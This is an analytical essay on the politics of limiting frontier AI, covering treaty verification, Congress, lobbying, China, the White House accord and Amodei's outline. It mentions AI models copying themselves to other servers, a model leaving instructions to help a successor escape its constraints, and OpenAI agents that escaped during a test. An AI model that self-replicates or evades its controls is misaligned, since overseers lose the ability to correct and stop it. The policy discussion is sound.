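Verification is the best reason for the campaign to cite chemical weapons rather than biological ones. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the campaign also cites, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate. Arias (2025), in *The OPCW Is More Necessary Than Ever*, reports that its 193 member states declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all of these weapons.

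Inspections did not catch everything, even while Üzümcü was in charge. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but attacks with chlorine and sarin continued. OPCW investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several of them. The treaty still removed most of Syria's arsenal and gave investigators the authority to identify who had broken the rules.

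AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* argues that the chemical weapons treaty depends on controlling physical things such as toxins and factories, while AI shifts the danger to algorithms and data. This overstates the contrast, since inspectors could count the chips used to train a frontier model, but the count could not show whether the model would copy itself to another server.

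A test could show this only roughly. If a model makes no attempt to copy itself in 20 trials, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials with no attempts. Even then, the result would apply only to the situations tested, and attackers look for the ones testers missed. Even according to the OECD article, developers of today's language models "probably" cannot prove their systems will stay within a red line.

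It leaves this problem to developers. A nuclear operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting a reactor, and does not get permission just because the proof is difficult. The principle is good, but its consequences are drastic. If regulators demanded such proof and nobody could supply it, a ban on a few behaviours would stop the release of every new frontier model until researchers found a different way to build them. Some signatories would welcome this, and Stuart Russell has argued for something close to it. But the former ministers probably did not all understand the call this way, and the 20 governments probably would not accept it. If regulators accepted ordinary tests instead, companies could comply, but some dangerous models would probably pass.

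### Treaties without the United States and China

The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI companies, signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call. At the UN a day after the September statement, Donald Trump rejected international control of AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris discussions, but Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call.

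The campaign replies that the Mine Ban Treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons went ahead without the largest military powers. These are poor precedents for frontier AI. No country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban, so it has not removed any warheads. Finland, Estonia and Latvia, whose leaders all signed the September statement, left the Mine Ban Treaty around the turn of 2026 because of the threat from Russia, which never joined it.

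By contrast, the worldwide ban on chemical weapons followed a 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which had the largest stockpiles, to stop production and destroy most of what they had. By this precedent, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would matter more than another 20 signatures. Senior officials from the two countries pledged further talks on AI safety on 20 September, The Straits Times reported. In 2024 their leaders agreed that people, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. That agreement has no inspectors, and neither government gave up anything it was known to want.

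The campaign sometimes overstates how much powerful countries have already accepted. It counts US vice president JD Vance among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's speech. It also points out that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, but those members include China, which runs one of the largest surveillance systems in the world.

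Some critics think treaty talks are a distraction. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, said a global agreement would take years while companies carried on undisturbed, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison. Governments could do this while negotiating, and prosecutions would give them practice at deciding what counts as a violation. But existing laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and the red lines on AI behaviours are meant to prevent harms that nobody could undo.

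The countries that have signed have some power even without the United States and China. The EU can keep a company out of a market of about 450 million people. The Netherlands signed both texts and is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements. Neither the September statement nor the Paris Call mentions chip exports or exclusion from a market.

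## What stops a supported bill from becoming law in Congress

Congress could restrict American developers more directly than any treaty, but it enacts very few of the bills its members introduce. In 2023 and 2024, members introduced more than 16,000 bills and joint resolutions, and 274 became law, or about one in 60. The real rate is somewhat higher, because leaders often fold small bills into larger ones that count only once. Congress numbers bills roughly in order of introduction, and the superintelligence ban is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, so members of the present Congress had introduced about 16,000 bills by late September 2026.

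If Sanders reintroduces the ban in January 2027 as planned, several people could stop it, some of them without casting a vote.

### Committee chairs

In each chamber the parliamentarian, a non-partisan official, advises which committee should receive a new bill. Sponsors can influence this by how they draft the bill. The ban probably went to the House oversight committee because it would create a government department. A bill giving the same powers to the Energy Department might have gone elsewhere. In the House several committees can share a bill, and each can delay it.

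The committee's chair then decides whether to take up the bill, and most bills stop here. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda. The Senate version of the ban would probably return to Commerce, where the senior Democrat is Maria Cantwell of Washington. She may prefer to spend the committee's time on her own framework, which according to Crowell & Moring would require developers to report incidents such as losing control of an agent. Sanders is in line to chair the committee that handles health, education and labour. He could hold hearings there on AI and jobs, but the committee could not normally mark up his ban.

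Members of the minority party have even less influence. In August 2026, Casar and other House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted AI chief executives to testify under oath, but only Speaker Mike Johnson could arrange that, according to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that a month later 107 House Democrats, about half the total, asked Johnson to cancel the recess and vote on AI safeguards. The House left for the elections without such a vote.

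House members can get around a chair or a Speaker with a discharge petition. Once a committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days, 218 signatures force a vote. In November 2025, Khanna and Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, used one to force a vote on releasing the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, over Johnson's opposition. The petition needed signatures from every Democrat and four Republicans. Supporters of AI limits could try this against Democratic chairs in 2027, but members rarely sign a petition against their own party's leaders, who control their committee seats.

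### The argument over a select committee

Responsibility for AI is spread across so many committees that some Democrats want a new one. In a letter to the two candidates for Senate leader, Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee that "could complement the work of our other relevant committees". He also asked the next leader to consider banning recursive self-improvement. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, one of the two candidates, preferred a joint House-Senate committee. Under his plan, existing committees would keep working on bills that were nearly ready, while the joint committee developed proposals on subjects that span several committees (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

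The incoming committee chairs were less keen on a select committee on AI. Ron Wyden of Oregon, who will lead the Finance Committee, wanted "to see the specifics", and Sanders did not endorse the idea, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of Commerce, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Their reaction resembles the lobbying by incoming House chairs that Lau and colleagues described. Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their Senate leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, and he has not taken a position on the idea.

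Chairs, many of whom waited years for the job, care about jurisdiction because it determines whose name goes on a law and whom companies and colleagues have to persuade. They also object that a new committee would need rules, members and staff before it could do anything, while the existing ones already have bills in progress. Zoe Lofgren of California, who is in line to chair the House science committee, named AI as one of her three legislative priorities in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*. Jeffries seems to have anticipated the problem in December 2025, when he set up a party commission on AI. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Lofgren's office, lists her and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on Energy and Commerce, as co-chairs by virtue of their committee posts.

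Climate policy offers a precedent for an AI committee. In 2007 Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming, chaired by Representative Ed Markey. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce, objected, and the new committee got no power to write legislation. It could hold hearings and attract attention, but when Markey and Henry Waxman wrote a major climate bill two years later, the bill went through Energy and Commerce. An AI committee with the same powers would leave the existing chairs in control of AI legislation.

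More than 50 advocacy groups focused on committee chairs instead. A chair who wants a bill can move it without any new committee. Two days after the midterms, the groups asked party leaders to give committee posts only to members who would support enforceable rules and oppose overriding stronger state laws, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

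### Floor time and the 60-vote threshold

Democrats won 56% of the House vote in November to the Republicans' 42%, the widest margin for either party in 50 years, according to NPR's *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years* (2026). By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, counting independents who sit with the Democrats. Three House races were still undecided, including two in Louisiana headed to December runoffs. If everyone votes and no Democrat defects, a bill would need the following numbers.

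| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House will therefore be the easiest place to pass a limit, but only if its leaders want to. The Speaker effectively controls the Rules Committee, which decides which major bills reach the floor and which amendments members can offer. The Democrats' plan for their first 100 days begins with health care and the cost of living, according to WFTV's *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*. Tom Suozzi, a centrist New York Democrat, said members should spend 75% of their time on affordability and 25% on accountability, which would leave no time for AI. Investigations will also take time.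 Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list promised inquiries and information demands on subjects from Nvidia to Google's dealings with schools.

House Democrats could lose 41 of their own members' votes and still pass a bill without Republican support. In 2009, 44 Democrats voted against the Waxman and Markey climate bill, which passed 219 to 212 only because eight Republicans supported it. If 44 Democrats opposed an AI limit next year and no Republican voted for it, it would fall three votes short. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described the party as already split in June between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation.

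The Senate is harder because any senator can prolong debate, and ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes no matter how many senators are present. Even a bill with 60 supporters takes a lot of time. Suppose Schumer tries to bring up a bill on a Monday and opponents refuse. He files a motion to end debate on whether to consider the bill, and the Senate votes on the motion on Wednesday. Opponents can then use 30 more hours, until Thursday evening. Once the Senate takes up the bill, Schumer has to repeat the process to get a final vote, probably around the middle of the following week. A leader will rarely spend that long on a bill he expects to fail.

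Thune, Cruz and Hawley have all worked on AI safety bills, and if they and every Democrat supported one, it would be one vote short. But their ideas are much milder than a ban, and some Democrats may also resist strict limits, including the new senators from Kansas, Mississippi and Texas. If six Democrats opposed a bill, its sponsors would need ten Republicans. They would probably have to give up part of the text for each extra vote, as happened when the governors of California and New York negotiated with state legislators. The House would then have to accept the weaker version, because both chambers must pass the same text.

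The Senate can reach 60 votes on AI-related matters when both parties see a benefit. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centres, Crowell & Moring reported. Without such agreement, control of the Senate is not enough. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, note that several AI bills with bipartisan support failed during Schumer's last period as majority leader. They partly blame his closed forums, which gave voters little chance to learn about the proposals, while Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. The 2009 climate bill never reached a Senate vote, although it had the support of the president and of a party with as many as 60 senators.

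With a simple majority, Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule for bills, as the two parties have already done for nominations. That would be a large step, but it would do little immediately for supporters of a superintelligence ban, because the bill would then go to Donald Trump, who could veto it.

### The veto and the end of a Congress

A president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign a bill or return it to Congress. If he does neither while Congress is in session, the bill becomes law without his signature, so Trump could let a popular AI bill through without endorsing it. If he vetoed it and every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need about 18% of House Republicans and a quarter of Republican senators. Trump vetoed ten bills in his first term, and Congress overrode one of those vetoes.

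Unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress. The next Congress ends on 3 January 2029, 17 days before Trump's term does, so every bill it passes will go to him unless he leaves office early. A ban he opposes therefore needs either a veto override or a new president.

The end of a Congress is less of an obstacle to a bill with broad support. The Take It Down Act, which Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The Senate passed it in December 2024, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May. Large technology companies supported the act, which restricts a harmful use that almost nobody defends and does not limit what developers can build.

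### Chip limits and the defence bill

Supporters of a measure can avoid a separate vote by adding it to a bill that Congress has to pass. The usual choice is the defence authorisation bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Members of both parties used this route in 2026 to restrict the sale of AI chips to China.

In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add the GAIN AI Act to that year's defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for advanced chips. Nvidia and the White House persuaded negotiators to remove it. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a different measure, the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the defence bill the House passed later that year had no comparable limits.

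A scandal at Nvidia then changed the politics. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after acknowledging an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, an allegation that Trump rejects. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its directors. The same day, Jeffries called for "ironclad export control legislation" in the defence bill and appealed to "traditional Republicans", according to Parks (2026), in *Jeffries wants NDAA to include ‘ironclad export control’ with Jensen Huang back*. Speaker Johnson also backed chip restrictions.

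Nvidia CEO Huang faced two hearings in the first week of December. Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, kept its members out of the first, a closed session on 1 December, so only four representatives questioned Huang, according to Drozdiak and Birnbaum in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*. Crawford had said he was concerned that members might reveal classified information. At the second, a public Senate Banking Committee hearing two days later, Huang said the best chips should go to American companies, and Banks asked why Nvidia had fought his bill to ensure this.

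Shortly before that hearing began, the committee's chair, Tim Scott, approved adding three chip bills to the final defence text. His was the last approval needed, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell and comparable chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that companies could still service some machines in China with American permission. By 4 December the limits were in the bill, but neither chamber had passed the final version and Trump had not signed it.

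This route still needs the chairs' consent, since Scott could have kept the measures out, but it saves floor time and makes the measures harder to veto. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, that of the defence bill passed in December 2020. He objected partly because the bill did not repeal Section 230, the liability shield for websites. The House voted to override by 322 to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13.

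A limit on frontier development would be harder to add to the defence bill. The chip bills tighten an existing export licensing system and target a foreign rival, and Trump has said that China should not get Blackwell chips. The chip bills also help American developers by holding back Chinese ones. A licensing rule for frontier development would restrict American developers, and opponents could say it had no place in a defence bill. From January Democrats will lead the committees that write the defence bill, so a duty to report incidents or test models used by the military might be included. The final text will still need some Republican votes in the Senate.

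### Taking a position

Members keep introducing bills that have little chance of passing. In *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974), the political scientist David Mayhew explained this by assuming that members of Congress care only about re-election. That gives them a reason for "position taking", which means making public statements that voters will like. Voters can easily check what a member said or sponsored, but can seldom tell whether one member out of 535 caused a law to pass or fail. A member can therefore gain as much from announcing a bill as from the months of bargaining needed to enact it.

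The autumn of 2026 fits Mayhew's account well. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported that possible presidential candidates for 2028 were hurrying to publish AI plans. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced his the day before Sanders and Casar released their bill. Mayhew's account also implies that sponsors have less reason to perfect a bill they don't expect to pass. That may help explain the bill's unclear definition of superintelligence, though the sponsors also wrote the bill quickly.

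But the desire for re-election cannot explain every member's support. Sanders is 85 and does not face voters again until 2030, if he runs at all. Romney introduced his AI bill two weeks before he retired. Richard Fenno, another political scientist of the 1970s, found that members also wanted influence within Congress and good policy. A member who sincerely fears superintelligence would introduce the same bill and give the same speeches as one who wants attention, so we cannot infer the motive from the bill alone. Actions that carry political risk are better evidence. The four Republicans who signed the Epstein petition defied their Speaker, while a member who co-sponsors a bill that leaders will never schedule risks almost nothing.

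Taking a position can also have effects later. Banks's bill failed in 2025, but it put the issue on the agenda, and he had a replacement ready when the Nvidia scandal broke. The sponsors of AI limits may hope that another incident will create a similar opening for their bills.

### The human cloning bans

Congress has tried before to ban a technology that did not yet exist. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, members proposed bans on cloning people. A Senate bill failed in February 1998, when only 42 senators voted to end debate. In July 2001 the House passed the Human Cloning Prohibition Act by 265 votes to 162, with penalties of up to ten years in prison. It passed a similar bill in February 2003 by 241 to 155. President George W. Bush supported a ban, and polls found that nearly nine in ten Americans thought human cloning was morally wrong.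 Neither House bill became law, and the United States still has no federal ban on human cloning.

Almost everyone in Congress opposed creating a cloned baby, but members disagreed about whether scientists should be allowed to clone embryos for medical research without implanting them. The House bills banned both, and in 2001 the House voted 249 to 178 against an alternative that would have allowed the research. In the Senate, Sam Brownback led supporters of the full ban, while Orrin Hatch and Dianne Feinstein wanted to ban only the cloning of babies. Neither side had 60 votes, and neither would accept the other's bill.

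AI limits could fail in the same way. Many members would vote to ban a machine that nobody could control, but they disagree about the research that might lead to one. Much of the criticism of the Sanders and Casar bill concerns its restrictions on precursors to superintelligence, not its ban on superintelligence. A narrower bill might attract more votes, but it would leave companies free to do most of the work that its supporters fear.

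In some ways the cloning bans had an easier path, because they had a president's support and no large industry planned to profit from cloning babies. The lack of a law has also mattered less than supporters feared, because the Food and Drug Administration claims authority over human cloning and there is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a baby. Scientists had little to gain by trying, whereas AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to compete with one another.

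In November 2001, a British court ruled that existing rules did not cover cloned embryos. The government wanted a ban and controlled Parliament's timetable, and Parliament passed one in under three weeks. The law made it a crime to implant a cloned embryo in a woman but did not ban research, the compromise the US House of Representatives had rejected four months earlier.

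## Lobbying, campaign money and the argument about China

No large industry stood to lose money from a cloning ban, but limits on frontier AI would restrict some of the richest companies in the world. These companies can press legislators through lobbyists, campaign advertising and the argument that limits would help China. They do not all want the same thing, however, and in the most expensive contest over AI in 2026, more of the industry's money supported the candidate who wanted stricter rules.

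### Lobbying and super PACs

Companies report their federal lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. Meta lobbies on many subjects, including privacy and child safety, so its total shows little about how much it spends lobbying on frontier models. The reports list the bills that lobbyists worked on but not whether the client supported them, so a company trying to weaken a licensing bill could file the same report as one trying to pass it.

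Election spending is easier to interpret, because an advertisement supports or opposes a candidate. Much of it comes from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, the best-known super PAC on the industry's side, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The group says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*).

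A rival network, Public First, backs candidates who want safety rules. Anthropic gave one of its groups $20 million in February 2026, but it is unclear how much of that reached election campaigns. Brown and his co-authors describe the groups as partly funded by Anthropic, while Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* calls the funding indirect and links to an article arguing that Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections. Even if that is right, a donation that covers a network's other work can free up other donors' money for advertisements.

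### The Bores contest

Alex Bores, one of the two sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, ran for a Manhattan seat in the US House in 2026. The district is safely Democratic, so the party's 23 June primary effectively decided the seat. Bores wanted mandatory reporting, independent safety tests for frontier models and emergency plans that might include a kill switch. Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, and by June he was still the only candidate it had opposed.

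Its advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that he says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Joe Lonsdale, one of Palantir's founders, is among Leading the Future's donors. The group objected to Bores's position on AI but paid for advertisements about something else, presumably because attacking safety rules would have won few votes in Manhattan.

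The main outside spending, according to Transformer, was as follows.

| Spender | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of Public First | Supporting Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor | Supporting Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and others worried about AI safety | Supporting Bores | $2.5 million |
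| Leading the Future | Opposing Bores | More than $8 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor | Supporting Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |

The groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. But with Bloomberg's money included, spending was about $19 million for Bores and $18 million for his opponents. Lasher won with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

Spending by the two sides does not explain the result well, because Lasher was the favourite throughout. He had worked for the district's long-serving representative, Jerry Nadler, and for Governor Hochul, and both endorsed him. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% on the day before the vote, while Lasher's rose from 61% to 68%. Bores gained mostly as other candidates' chances fell. The attacks also brought him national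 press coverage and prompted much of the spending in his favour. Nobody can know how he would have done without the attacks or that spending.

Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about influencing other politicians, and Bores warned that its spending would deter them from regulating AI. The model for this strategy is Fairshake, a cryptocurrency-funded super PAC that spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Brown lost, but Ohio had become strongly Republican, so it is also unclear how much the spending contributed to his defeat. Even if such spending changes few votes, the threat of it can deter cautious legislators, who have little to gain from testing it.

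Deterrence is hard to measure because nobody records the bills that members decide not to introduce. The visible evidence after June suggests it was limited. Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act a month after the primary, although the Hugging Face attack had become public in between. In November voters elected Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed ban on dangerous releases. Lasher supports a national moratorium on building data centres, and in his victory speech he told the two big AI companies that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you".

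### The China argument

Donald Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could catch up, and has warned that strict ones could slow American progress, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Leading the Future wants a national framework that ensures America "wins the race against China". Senator Ted Cruz built his 2025 hearing around the same race. Trump also sees the industry as driving the stock market, AP reported, so China is not his only reason for opposing limits.

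The argument about China depends on the premise that the country with the most capable AI will gain military and economic advantages. A limit in American law would slow American companies but leave Chinese ones free to continue. If the limit lasted long enough, the advantage would pass to an authoritarian government, and the world would face the same technology under worse control. Someone who fears superintelligence can accept this reasoning and oppose limits that apply only to Americans.

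The strength of the argument about China depends on how long a limit would delay American companies and how far ahead the United States is. A duty to report an incident within 72 hours would barely delay a training run, but a waiting period would cause a longer delay. Suppose American companies are ten months ahead, each trains two major new models a year, and a law makes them wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The waits add up to about six months a year. If all of that time were lost and Chinese companies kept their pace, the lead would last 20 months. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models during each wait. A permanent ban would eventually eliminate any lead.

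Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replies that the United States should protect its lead so that it can be careful. He would stop shipments of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access from China to data centres, and do more to protect model weights. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he supports the three chip bills that negotiators added to the defence bill.

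Export controls do not need China's consent, but the US government has to be able to check where the chips go. An exporter may legally sell chips to a company in a third country that then rents them to a Chinese developer. Tracking chips, as the Chip Security Act would require, would help with this problem, but it would not stop a Chinese company from distilling an American model by collecting its answers through thousands of ordinary accounts.

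The White House argues that China's progress is too dangerous to allow safety laws at home, but it weakened that argument in 2025 when it helped Nvidia keep out of the defence bill a rule giving American buyers priority for advanced chips. If China's progress is that dangerous, it should also justify selling China fewer chips. Supporters of the sales answer that they keep China dependent on American technology. That may be true, but it is a bet that Chinese companies will gain less from the chips than their government loses by relying on them.

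Another reply to the China argument is to limit AI development in both countries. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. He accepts the China argument's main premise, and if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

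This plan depends on verification more than any other. American officials would have to detect secret training runs to know whether a deal was working, and judge whether China was negotiating sincerely or using the pause to catch up. If the pause began before a deal, the risk that China was using it to catch up would exist from the first day. The two governments took a small step in September, when they agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither side can use it to check what the other has not reported.

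Representative Jill Tokuda and several retired security officials have argued that the United States and China face the same danger. Of the replies to the argument about China, this one depends least on verification. But if Chinese leaders thought they had a good chance of keeping control of AI, American officials would still need a way to inspect Chinese laboratories.

### The White House accord

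Trump's alternative to legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that he signed on 29 September 2026 with six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and make a board committee responsible for fixing any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a clause committing the companies to ensure their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", an obvious response to the summer's incidents.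 The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can decide how strict its own audit will be.

If OpenAI had followed these promises in June, the alert about its escaped agents might have reached a board committee instead of stopping with on-call staff. That would have been an improvement, but the company could still have let the test continue, and no official would have known. The accord does not count as a legal limit, even one as weak as a minimal disclosure duty.

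Voluntary measures can still give undecided legislators a reason to delay a law. Many of the bills in Congress would require outside audits, and a member who opposes these bills can now say that the companies have already agreed to audits. Senate talks on a bipartisan safety bill had stalled by the day of the signing. There is no evidence that the accord stalled them, but it did nothing to make a bill seem more urgent. However, the accord includes the concession that "it may make sense to codify these steps", which supporters of a law could quote to all six companies.

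Trump's public statements have been much less open to legislation than the document he signed. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* quotes a September post in which he said the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He has also called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. His administration's legislative framework, published by the White House (2026), asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand frontier models, but that capacity alone would not enable them to stop one.

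A strong president can provide some check on AI development. In June the administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. But a president with the power to halt models at will could also decide never to use it.

### Amodei's outline and the answers to it

In June 2025, Amodei asked for a national transparency standard under which developers would publish their testing plans, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. A year later he went further, calling for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

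In October 2026 Anthropic privately gave members of Congress a draft bill that would have created a narrow version of this power. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to halt a model, and that no other agency could have suspended one. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although the company had said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law.

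On 30 November Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a stronger law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants risk assessments, testing, and independent evaluators who work inside every frontier company with almost the same access as employees. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares the evaluators' role to bank supervision. A waiting period, which a regulator could extend, would slow recursive self-improvement. The regulator could also stop the training or use of a model whose abilities had passed a set threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on computing power but proposes no values for the thresholds. Federal law would set a minimum, states could mostly go further, and companies would remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

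| | Anthropic's October draft | Amodei's November outline | Sanders and Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A regulator | A new AI department |
| Grounds | Near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from listed causes | Unacceptable risk, or abilities that outrun safeguards | No approval, or a banned ability |
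| Stages covered | Release and use | Training, internal use and release | Training, modification and release |
| Delay before further development | None | 60 to 90 days after a major advance | Until the department has staff and rules |
| Superintelligence | Not banned | Not banned | Banned permanently |

Representative Greg Casar responded to the outline on the day Amodei published it. He repeated that AI "too powerful for humans to control" must be illegal, and pointed to the bill he had introduced with Bernie Sanders. Sanders has compared slowing down to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. They object that once a waiting period ends, the company can carry on towards the same system.

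This is a sound criticism of the waiting period alone, but Amodei's last principle would let a regulator block an uncontrollable model for as long as its safeguards fell short. Amodei and Casar mainly disagree over whether Congress should decide now that superintelligence is too dangerous or leave a regulator to judge each model as it appears. Amodei's approach leaves room for safety research to succeed, while Casar's does not depend on a regulator resisting a trillion-dollar company every few months.

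Other legislators had pressed Amodei on his September proposals for embedded evaluators, a slower pace and coordination with China. According to ANI's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ro Khanna wanted a ban on self-improving AI, mandatory liability and criminal penalties. Ted Lieu asked whether Amodei would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, "now and in the future". The five principles in the later outline don't include the ability to shut a model down either.

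The waiting period also has a gap, because some safety research also helps build the next model. Under the 90-day version, a company that finished training a major new model on 1 March could not use it to advance the next generation until 30 May, but could use it for safety work in the meantime. Teaching a model to follow long instructions reliably, for example, makes it both easier to control and more useful for building its successor. Someone outside the company would have to check which kind of work the model was doing. Andrew Yoon, of the AI safety non-profit CivAI, objected that even the proposed waits were too short, Common Dreams reported.

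Anthropic is itself trying out a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants in law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company could fairly say that with a longer wait it would lose ground to rivals that were not waiting. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, argues that outsiders cannot check either this wait or the six-week delay to the company's next training run, because only Anthropic knows the original schedule. It also notes that the company's October stock market filing disclosed a delay of more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing is some evidence that the delay is real, but not that it is long enough.

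### Which limits companies accept

All six signatories of the accord have promised to bring in outside auditors voluntarily. OpenAI also wants a federal law with testing standards and incident reporting, but no longer asks for licensing. Anthropic now accepts the most regulation in principle, including mandatory audits and a regulator that could stop a training run. No leading American developer has accepted a pause that would bind only American companies, or a permanent ban on superintelligence.

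Amodei gives several reasons for rejecting a pause. Only one of them, the fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, would disappear if China agreed to stop and inspectors could confirm that it had. Thezvi therefore asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, China is not the reason he disagrees with Casar, and a perfect verification system would not resolve their disagreement.

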